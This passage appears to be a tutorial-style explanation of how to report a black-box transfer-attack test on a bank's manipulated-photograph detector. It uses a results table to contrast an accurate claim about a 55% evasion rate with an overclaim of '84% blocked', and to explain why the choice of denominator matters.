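| Eligible surrogates | Any model an outsider could download or train, but none that learned from private photographs or the target's answers. The team fixed the pool before the test |
| Target | Flags 1% of 10,000 authentic photographs and catches 1,000 of 1,250 manipulated ones before the attack |
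| Attack | Input diversity with momentum at 8/255, for 100 rounds with five altered copies each, or 2.5 million gradient computations for the 1,000 photographs and five surrogates |
| Tuning | On surrogates 2 and 3, with 300 photographs kept out of the test |
| Success on the attack's own surrogate | 98% to 100% for surrogates 1 to 4, and 81% for surrogate 5 |
| Random-noise control | 3% of photographs pass within five attempts |
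| Source-averaged rate | 16.2% (95% interval 15.0% to 17.4%) |
| Best-single-surrogate rate | 40% (37% to 43%) |
| Pool worst-case rate | 55% (52% to 58%) |
| Rate for pools of one to five surrogates | 16.2%, 28.8%, 39.0%, 47.6%, 55.0% |
| Outside this test | White-box attacks, query attacks, and attackers with private data |
| Released | Attack code, exact model versions and the 5,000 pass-or-fail results |

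The fifth surrogate added 7.4 points on average, so the pool is too small to show where the pool-size curve flattens. Because the outsider has five attempts and the pool has five surrogates, the worst-case rate of 55% is also the success rate of an outsider who sends one example from each surrogate, and the team doesn't have to treat it as a theoretical limit.

A claim that matches this evidence would be:

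> Adversarial examples built on five models available to an outsider evaded the detector for 55% of the manipulated photographs it normally catches, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and five attempts per photograph. A single attempt using a randomly chosen model succeeded for 16%. The success rate was still rising as the team added models, so an outsider with more attempts and other models could do better.

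An overclaim from the same data would be:

> The detector blocks 84% of black-box attacks.

The 84% is 100% minus the source-averaged rate. It describes an outsider who has one attempt and is as likely to choose surrogate 4 as surrogate 1, although anyone can download the public model that surrogate 1 starts from. "Black-box attacks" also includes query attacks, which the team never ran. A reader would probably take the sentence to cover all manipulated photographs, but the calculation excludes the 250 that the detector misses without any attack.

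Those 250 also affect the first claim. If their altered versions still get through, an outsider with five attempts gets 800 of the 1,250 manipulated photographs (64%) past the detector. The bank's fraud managers need this figure because it includes both the detector's ordinary misses and the effect of the attack. Engineers comparing defences need the 55%, which measures only the effect of the attack. The team can publish both if it states the denominator of each.
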